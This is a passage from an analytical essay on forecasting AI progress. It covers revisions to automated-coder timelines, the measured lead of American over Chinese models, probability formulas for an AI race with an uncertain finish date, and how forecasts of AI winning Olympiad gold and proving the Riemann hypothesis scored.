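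The authors still defend the idea of an infinite time horizon. When a physicist called it "unphysical" in the comments on the December 2025 version, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied with a toy model in which modest, steady improvement makes an AI's time horizon infinite. Suppose people gain 2 points for every hour they spend on a task, while an AI gets 10 points at once and then gains 1 an hour. People overtake the AI after 10 hours, which is its time horizon. If the AI improves to 1.5 points an hour, people need 20 hours. At 1.9 they need 100, and at 2 they never catch up.

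The physicist answered that the performance of both people and AIs levels off with more time, and that an AI doesn't need to handle infinitely long tasks to be superhuman. Reliably doing ten-year tasks would be enough, because a career contains perhaps ten years of uninterrupted programming. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were an oversimplification but thought the conclusion still held with curved ones. He also thought it reasonable to assume a constant doubling time with a lower threshold, which the model can represent.

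The toy model shows that the time horizon can become infinite, because it measures AI against people and stops making sense once people never outperform AI. The model doesn't justify the figure of 10% per doubling or predict when the horizon would become infinite.

In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter took this as strong evidence against the faster curve, which reached 4 hours at the end of 2025 on the *AI 2027* chart. That line was much steeper than the median inputs imply, since they give about 70 minutes for the same date. For August 2025, the median inputs give 32 minutes if the doubling time is constant and 33 if it shrinks. GPT-5 scored slightly below both, so its result is evidence against the chart's line but almost no evidence about whether the doubling time is shrinking.

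A longer record hardly helps to distinguish a steady doubling time from a shrinking one. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a steady doubling time of 3.6 months produces 5.6 doublings, and so does one that starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling. Although both trends start and end this period at the same level, the one with the shrinking doubling time reaches 10 work-years in April 2028 and the other in early 2030.

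### How the forecasts changed

In December 2025 the group replaced the timelines model with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A commenter objected that no company will ever face this choice, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether the milestone had been reached. The reply was that the alternatives all seemed worse.

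The new model tracks *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and uses METR's trend to estimate how much an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo's median for the milestone was late 2029. He said that when *AI 2027* came out, his median had been 2028 and Lifland's had been the early 2030s.

Three months later, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give two main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. First, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's revised tasks and its results for newer models. Second, he lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The first change follows from measurements, but the second is a judgment about how well a time horizon translates into useful work, and one impressive model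 is weak evidence for it.

Lifland's threshold was 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, he changed Kokotajlo's inputs to his own one at a time. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the forecast for the automated coder from June to October 2028. The higher threshold then moved it another 14 months, to December 2029. If doubling times had stayed constant at 4.5 months, a threshold 125 times as high would have added 31 months, so the model's accelerating trend cuts the effect of this disagreement by more than half.

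Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to avoid this problem in their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They say it is unclear whether *any* finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and add two other measures, *coding uplift* and revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, these take 21 months, which gives a forecast of spring 2028.

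Uncertainty about the threshold now matters much less. The full model gives an uplift of 32 for an automated coder instead of 20, which adds only three or four months. The largest uncertainty is now the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, while Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey. The same extrapolation takes 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. This shift is some progress, because companies can at least measure the current uplift, while nobody can yet measure the threshold.

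The revenue method relates the leading AI company's sales to its models' capability and relies on a guess about how much such a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the update says its authors may have unknowingly favored their existing views.

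They also checked *AI 2027* against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With later data, the August estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

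Halstead gave the clearest probabilities for specific deadlines. With his inputs, the model's probability of an automated coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of the actual date also has to account for a possible deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone past January 2030, Halstead's 60% becomes 48%.

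### Learning from a missed deadline

Lifland's revised trend model gave a 10% chance that a superhuman coder would be built by April 2026 and a 50% chance by February 2029. Nobody had built one by April 2026. That alone lowers the chance of arrival by February 2029 only slightly, from 50% to (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%.

A forecaster who also tracks the time horizon can learn more, because it helps explain why the milestone hasn't arrived. In the earlier example, three thresholds were equally likely and the chance of automation within two years was 56%. If after one year the time horizon has grown tenfold to 270 hours, exactly on trend, and coding still isn't automated, then the threshold of one work-month is ruled out. The other two are equally likely, and the chances of reaching them in the remaining year are 73% and less than 1%, which gives a combined chance of 37%. The forecast has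 dropped by 19 percentage points even though progress was as fast as expected.

If the time horizon had reached only 100 hours after that year, the AI would be below all three thresholds, so the milestone's absence would not be evidence for or against any of them. The slow growth would instead be evidence about drift. Suppose the estimate of 3.6 months per doubling rests on 20 months of data. Adding a year with 1.9 doublings instead of 3.3 raises the average doubling time only to 4.3 months, and one slow year might be bad luck. Someone who believes the trend has changed for good would discard the older data and use 6.3 months.

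When a reader asked what a year of results would do to the forecast, one author replied that more data should narrow it on average. But the author thought a slow year could leave them less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over a longer stretch of years in which computing power and staff also grow more slowly.

The largest surprise so far was in the other direction, toward faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the published measurement is an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

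In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, a later milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

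In one method, they kept only the simulations in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November. The median date for the milestone in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth between the two months was then slower than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

Filtering like this is the right way to update a model that is roughly correct. Here it discards more than 96% of the runs, which would leave fewer than 200 out of 5,000, all from the fast end of the inputs. It also treats the speed-up of 1.7 as a measurement, although METR's range would allow a much smaller one. A result to which the model assigned a probability of less than 4% is a reason to doubt the model as well as its inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the inputs and the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion.

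## The race to general AI, whose finish date nobody knows

Forecasts of automated coding estimate when some AI will cross a threshold. Forecasting a race also means estimating who will be ahead on that date. Stern's formula does this using the current lead and the remaining time. For general AI, nobody knows the remaining time, and measurements of the lead in 2026 range from about one month to about eight.

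### How far ahead is the leader?

A lead in test points means little to anyone who doesn't know the test, so analysts usually convert it into the time since the leader first had the follower's current ability. Epoch AI did this using its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

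Leads between American companies are smaller. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, Google was less than two months ahead of OpenAI and about three and a half months ahead of Anthropic. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order is uncertain.

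Dividing a gap in points by the yearly gain gives only a rough estimate of the lag in time. From January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI put the average lag at four. The best closed models had probably gained those last 8 points in little more than half the usual time.

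The choice of tests matters more than the conversion. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then. CAISI (2026) placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. The lag was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it had committed to its tests in advance and two were not public.

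Estimates of the American lead moved further apart in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the lead at a couple of weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index published by Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary calculation of Epoch's index. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at coding.

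Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag in cyber capabilities of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

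News reports often give the US lead over China as a percentage, which is the least useful form. Wilkins (2026), in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, quotes Stanford's finding that the top American model led by 2.7% on Arena in March, or about 40 points with top scores near 1,500. But the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the 2.7% would become 1.6% without any vote changing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives around 3% for October. The three reports may not use the same kind of score, so their figures don't establish a trend.

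### Looking back and looking forward

A follower that is six months behind the leader may need more or less than six months to reach the leader's present level, because the two can progress at different rates. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the lead is 7 points. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower needs 8.4 months to gain 7 points, and by then the leader will have gained almost 10 more.

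The difference was large for Kimi K3. scaling01 fitted trend lines to Epoch's index and found that Chinese models were 6.1 months behind when looking back. On the same trend lines, looking forward, they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 launch, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The score for Mythos Preview is an estimate, because Anthropic published only its own version of the index.

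The same blogger's trend lines for single companies show how uncertain estimates of drift are. Anthropic gained 25 index points a year if the trend includes Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, and 18 if it doesn't. OpenAI gained 14, so Anthropic's lead would grow by either 11 points a year or 4, depending on whether that one model is included.

Public models also give an incomplete picture. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* includes the argument that a race in which AI improves itself depends on the best internal model rather than the best public one. That seems right for a race to general AI, and it makes the relevant lead harder to measure.

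### Averaging over the finish date

Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead, and the lead has no drift and a volatility of 6 months per square-root year. The lead then typically changes by 6 months over one year and by 12 months over four. If the race ends in exactly four years, the probability that the leader is still ahead is Φ(6/12), or 69%.

If the finish date is unknown, a forecaster can work out the leader's chance of winning for each possible date and average the results, weighting each by how likely that date is. For example, suppose the race has a 20% chance of finishing at one year, 30% at two years, 30% at four years and 20% at ten years. The mean is still four years, but the leader's chance of winning is 73%, compared with 69% if the finish is known to come at four years.

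There is a shortcut if the race is equally likely to end at any moment, given that it hasn't ended yet. The remaining time then has an exponential distribution. If its mean is m years and the lead has no drift:

chance of finishing ahead = 1 − ½e^(−(L/σ) × √(2/m))

With a mean of four years, this gives 75%.

The formula follows from the chance that the follower catches up before the race ends. To make up 6 months, the follower must first make up 3 and then another 3. Because the hazard rate is constant, the second 3 months are as hard to make up as the first. The chances of the two steps therefore multiply, so the chance of making up a lead of L must have the form e^(−cL) for some constant c. The random movement of the lead raises the average of this expression at a rate of ½σ²c², while the risk that the race ends lowers it at a rate of 1/m. These rates must be equal, so c = √(2/m)/σ. In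 the example, the follower has a 70% chance of making up 3 months in time and a 70% × 70% = 49% chance of making up 6. Once the two are level, each is equally likely to win, so the leader's chance of losing is half of 49%, or about 25%.

If the follower gains 1.5 months a year, μ is −1.5. The expected lead after four years is zero, so a fixed date gives 50%. For the exponential finish, let r = √(μ² + 2σ²/m), which is 4.5 here. Then:

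chance of finishing ahead = 1 − ((r − μ)/(2r)) × e^(−L(r + μ)/σ²)

This gives 1 − 0.667 × 0.607, or 60%. The uncertain date helps the leader in both cases, and the chances at different fixed dates show why.

| Race ends after | No drift | Follower gains 1.5 months a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 77% |
| 2 years | 76% | 64% |
| 4 years | 69% | 50% |
| 8 years | 64% | 36% |
| 16 years | 60% | 23% |

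Without drift, a finish three years earlier than expected raises the leader's chance from 69% to 84%, while a finish three years later lowers it only to 65%. The chance can't fall below 50% however long the race lasts, which limits how much a late finish can hurt the leader. With drift against the leader, the chance can fall below 50%, but in this example an early finish still helps more than a late one hurts. A finish after one year raises the chance by 27 percentage points, and a finish after seven years lowers it by 11.

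Some of the increase comes from the shape of the exponential distribution. With a mean of four years, half of all finishes come within 2.8 years, and a fixed finish at 2.8 years already gives 73%. If "four years" was meant as a median, the mean is 5.8 years, which gives 72%.

An uncertain date can also hurt the leader if the lead is nearly safe. With no drift and a small spread of dates, uncertainty helps the leader only while L/(σ√T) is below √3, where the leader's chance of winning with a fixed date is about 96%. In the example, the 6-month lead has a 98% chance of holding with three months left. If the race is equally likely to end after one month or five, that chance drops to 97%, because an earlier date can hardly raise a chance already near 100%, while a later one can still lower it.

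### From measured leads to probabilities

The volatility of 6 months is an assumption, but Epoch's record allows a rough check. Without drift, a random path typically covers a range of about 1.6 × σ√T. The American lead varied between four and 14 months over three years, and this 10-month range suggests a volatility of 3.6 months. With that value, a 6-month lead gives the leader an 80% chance of still being ahead at a finish in four years, and 85% with the exponential finish. Three years of one race can't determine the volatility precisely, and some of the movement came from the timing of releases, since the lag grows by a month for every month in which the leader advances and the follower releases nothing.

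The next table keeps the volatility at 6 months, assumes no drift, and uses four of the leads that different measures gave in 2026.

| Lead | Basis | Ends in 1 year | Ends in 4 years | Exponential, mean 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 5 months | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4, CAISI's tests | 91% | 75% | 81% |
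| 11 months | Forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview | 97% | 82% | 86% |

The size of the lead, and any error in measuring it, matter more as the finish gets nearer. Suppose the estimate of a 6-month lead has a standard error of 3 months because nobody outside the companies has seen their newest models. This error adds a variance of 9 to σ²T. With four years left, σ²T is 144, so the leader's chance of winning hardly changes. With three months left, σ²T is also 9, and the leader's chance falls from 98% to 92%.

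The disagreement about drift matters more over several years. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines had China 2.9 months behind in July 2026 and overtaking the United States in late 2027, which means the lead shrinks by roughly 2 months a year. If that trend continued for four years, the United States would have only about a one-in-three chance of being ahead. On Epoch's index, the lead was 6.1 months and the lines never crossed, which gives the United States at least a 69% chance. Four years is a long way to extend either line, so a forecaster with no good reason to prefer one index should probably put the drift near zero and widen the range of outcomes, as with technologies that have short price records.

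A forecaster also has to choose the index that better measures what the race is about. Epoch's is better suited to general AI because it depends less on hand-picked weights. The Artificial Analysis index may be better for a race to win customers, since scaling01 thinks it reflects everyday usefulness, despite preferring Epoch's.

### When the racers set the finish date

So far, we have assumed that the finish date doesn't depend on who is ahead. But a race to general AI ends when one of the competitors reaches it, so the date and the winner depend on the same events.

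We can measure progress in months at today's pace, so that each competitor gains 12 months of progress a year on average. In this example, general AI is 48 months of progress away for the leader and 54 for the follower. Their progress varies independently, each with a volatility of 4.2, which gives the lead a volatility of 6, as before. The leader reaches general AI first about 69% of the time, the same as when the finish is fixed at four years away.

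But the finish date is now evidence about who won. If the race ends after exactly three years, the chance that the leader won is 83%, compared with 72% under the fixed-date formula. If it ends after exactly five, the chance is 57%, compared with 67%. An early finish takes unusual luck, and the leader needs less of it because it has less distance to cover. A late finish means that the leader has had bad luck, which raises the follower's chance of winning by more than the extra time alone would.

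Shocks that affect every company equally, such as a chip shortage or a published method that they all adopt, change the arrival date but not the lead. Suppose each competitor has a volatility of 6, the lead is 6 months, and four years remain. If their shocks are independent, the lead has a volatility of 8.5 and the leader has a 64% chance of finishing first. That chance rises to 69% if the shocks have a correlation of 0.5, and to 87% if the correlation is 0.9. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure who will build general AI first while being very unsure when it will arrive.

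Whether to average over dates depends on why the date is uncertain. If nobody knows the pace of the whole field, and a slower pace slows the trend and the random variation alike, the leader's chance stays at 69% at every pace, so averaging changes nothing. If nobody knows how much progress general AI requires, the race might end soon, before the follower has had much chance to catch up, or after a long stretch in which the lead can change hands. Averaging is right in this second case, and it gives the leader about a 75% chance if the required progress is exponentially distributed.

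The main source of disagreement about automated coding was the time horizon it would require, and the threshold for general AI is surely no clearer. Averaging is therefore probably closer to the truth, although some of the uncertainty is about the pace of progress.

### Followers who copy

A follower can learn from the leader's publications, hire its staff, or train on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links distillation to the uneven results of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the frontier on general tests but stayed well behind on cyberattacks. These results are consistent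 with the accusation, but a company that concentrated its own training on coding could get similar ones.

When a follower can copy the leader, the drift in the lead depends on the lead's size. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower whose monthly progress is its own research plus about 10.6% of the leader's current advantage in capability. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag, because copying adds less as the gap narrows. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

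Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the other values to fit, so the 81% is an output of the model rather than a measurement. The fading effect is more general, because copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it.

In the race calculation, copying pulls the lead toward a resting level, like the pull on Magnus Carlsen's chess rating. Suppose the 6-month lead has a volatility of 6 and the pull closes 63% of the difference between the lead and its resting level in a year. If the resting level is 6 months, because the follower copies well but does less research of its own, random changes no longer accumulate, and the leader's chance is 92% after four years and stays there. If the resting level is zero, today's lead makes almost no difference after four years, and the leader's chance is 51%.

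Epoch's record up to 2025 looks more like the first case, since Chinese models stayed between 4 and 14 months behind for three years. The smaller lags of 2026 may mean that the resting level is falling, but it may rise again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing pressures that include export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

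A lead in AI capability can also become quicker to close without getting smaller. In Gan's model, computing power continues to grow during an agreed pause, and either country could use it to advance in secret. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. Two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved.

### Effort that depends on the score

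Competitors who can see the lead may change how hard they try. An extra month of progress helps most when the race is close and nearly over. With one year left and a volatility of 6, it raises a tied competitor's chance of winning by nearly 7 percentage points, but raises the chance of a competitor 12 months behind by only about 1. With three months left, the gains are 13 points and almost zero. If progress is expensive, a competitor 12 months behind at that point has good reason to give up or try something riskier.

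Economists have studied this discouragement since the 1980s. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Harris and Vickers (1987) among the early models in which firms respond to a rival's progress, and can leapfrog the leader or become discouraged when behind. When the follower is discouraged, the race drifts in the leader's favor. In the running example, a drift of 1.5 months a year raises the leader's chance over four years from 69% to 84%.

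Fudenberg and Koh's own model can produce the opposite result. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both always race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level and then prefers to wait while the follower races to catch up, which shrinks the lead.

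The follower never gives up in this model because development has no direct cost. Real AI companies spend enormous sums, so the weaker ones may well give up. But a company that is behind can still earn money from a good AI model, which gives it a reason to continue even if it has no hope of finishing first.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and other American AI leaders expressed support. If the leading companies act on this and their rivals don't, a forecast based on past drift will overstate the leaders' chances. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rivals respond.

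### How AI race models turn a lead into a probability

Economists and philosophers have built many formal models of an AI race, mostly to study safety. The best-known early one, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), examines how wanting to finish first tempts teams to neglect safety. It is a static game in which each team makes a single decision. It doesn't model progress over time or the time remaining, so drift and volatility play no role in it.

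In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models the economic value of general AI as a random path with drift and volatility. This value is the same for both players, who are equally advanced, so neither has a lead. A player deploys its AI as soon as going first is worth as much as going second, which happens when the value reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). Here I is the cost of deployment, S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. Tan's main result is that the harm from a catastrophe does not affect this threshold, because both players would suffer it equally. Drift and volatility do not affect it either, and Tan notes that a different random process would leave the thresholds unchanged. Tan leaves the timing of deployment to later work.

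*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends the model by giving each player its own randomly moving value. Each player deploys when its value crosses the threshold, so the winner is the player whose value crosses first, much as in the example of two competitors with 48 and 54 months to go. Kapelko uses this to design a fee on cooperation between AI companies that would fund safety research. With measured starting values, the same set-up could also give each player's chance of deploying first.

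*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates a country's chance of winning from its lead over a rival. If the two countries' capabilities differ by Δ, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), a logistic curve with nearly the same shape as Φ. With a lead of 0.1, the front-runner wins 73% of the time if σ is 0.1 and 62% if σ is 0.2. If two countries are equal and one races while the other pauses, the one that races has an 82% chance of winning at the lower σ and 68% at the higher.

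The formula doesn't include time, so a given lead affects the odds as much ten years before the finish as on the last day. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But a larger σ only moves the odds toward 50–50, and the two countries' chances always add up to 100%. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence should lower both chances, leaving some probability that neither country wins.

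In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) measures a company's lead in months. Each month of lead multiplies the company's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 2.5/(2.5 + 1 + 1), or about 55%, chance of finishing first. If every company arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change, just as a shock that affects every company equally leaves the lead unchanged.

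The 55% is the chance of winning a commercial prize, and Gan states that it is not the chance of arriving first. Arrival dates in the model are certain, so the company with the head start always arrives first. It can still lose the prize, for instance if customers switch to a later AI model. Gan chose the value of κ at which three racing companies would each put half of their computing power into capability research, an assumption taken from a scenario, rather than estimating κ from past races.

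A comparison with Stern's formula shows how weak this advantage is. The table gives the chances against a single rival, with no drift, a volatility of 6 months and four years left.

| Head start | Gan, winning the prize | Stern's formula, finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 69% |
| 12 months | 71% | 84% |
| 24 months | 86% | 98% |

Against two level rivals with independent luck, a one-year lead gives 75% on Stern's assumptions, compared with Gan's 55%.

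None of these race models combines a measured lead with a remaining time, so the percentages calculated above from the leads of 2026 are worked examples that have not been tested on any finished race. The logistic formulas could easily include the remaining time T, because the logistic curve closely matches Φ when κ is about 1.7/(σ√T). A month of head start should therefore count for more as the finish approaches. With a volatility of 6 months, Gan's κ of 0.075 corresponds to a race with about 14 years left. The final stretch in Gan's model lasts only 18 months, for which κ would be 0.23, and a year's head start would multiply the odds by 16 instead of 2.5.

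## Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis: results that arrive all at once

The lead in a race to general AI changes from month to month, however poorly people measure it, whereas a mathematical conjecture stays open until someone proves or refutes it. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Most forecasters had thought both results unlikely by those dates.

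### Gold by 2025

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the problems. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, agreed to make predictions about it.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. The AI had to exist before the contest. Yudkowsky had given more than 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano recorded this as exactly 16%, because someone who states only a lower bound can claim extra credit if the event happens and loses nothing if it doesn't.

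Christiano had started below 4% and moved up after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. Four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, some problems are nearly mechanical, and an AI would get four attempts. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought an AI should be far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. He argued that specialized software might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6.

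In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a similar question. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, also had a question about Olympiad gold, but it required an open-source AI, according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Its forecast dates were therefore for a harder event.

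On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems. It scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, and Google DeepMind reported the same score for its own model two days later. Neither model solved problem 6, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. The result looked much like the commenter's 2015 example, except that it came from general language models rather than specialized solvers.

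Yudkowsky's wording clearly covers this result. It is harder to check whether Christiano's does, because outsiders can't easily tell when a company finished an unreleased model. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano traced the confusion to the early discussion, in which both men had talked about the end of 2025 instead of the date of the contest.

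### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true chance is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is lowest when q equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest belief.

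| Forecast | Chance of gold | Brier score | Score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Manifold price | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |

The best score went to a play-money market whose price one early trader had just pushed down from 58%. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than all five. When a single event happens, the forecast that gave it the highest probability always scores best, whatever the reasoning behind it.

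Christiano had said beforehand that if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had put the probability of gold twice as high. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, increasing his relative weight by about 10%. One commenter called the doubling far too strong an update, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

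Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. If the true probability were 16% for each of a series of independent questions, it would take nearly 90 questions, on average, for the evidence to favor 16% over 8% by twenty to one. AI forecasting has far fewer, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Questions about the same few years of AI progress also aren't independent.

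Still, Christiano thought the medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold by 2025 as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, its absence should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

By 2024, forecasters could measure how far AI was from olympiad gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that Google's AlphaProof system solved four of that year's six problems. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 points, one short of gold, though it took far longer than the contest allows. General language models looked much further from gold, solving only two of six problems at the 2025 American olympiad.

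### A proof without a gap

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states where a particular function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean users confirmed the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

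Earlier forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis differed by more than 15 years. In July 2025, the median forecast from 65 Metaculus users was April 2044, with a one-in-four chance of a proof by June 2030. These figures appeared beside another question on the site, casens' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). That November, the forecast was December 2059 on a separate Metaculus question that covered all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

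Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main Metaculus median was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved up to 2035 just before the announcement. He warns that many users don't keep their forecasts current. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier.

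In April 2026, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. Because the proof came from Anthropic, the answer is no, and a 3% forecast will earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0009. A trader who thought a proof was decades away could get the same score as one who expected Anthropic to find it that year.

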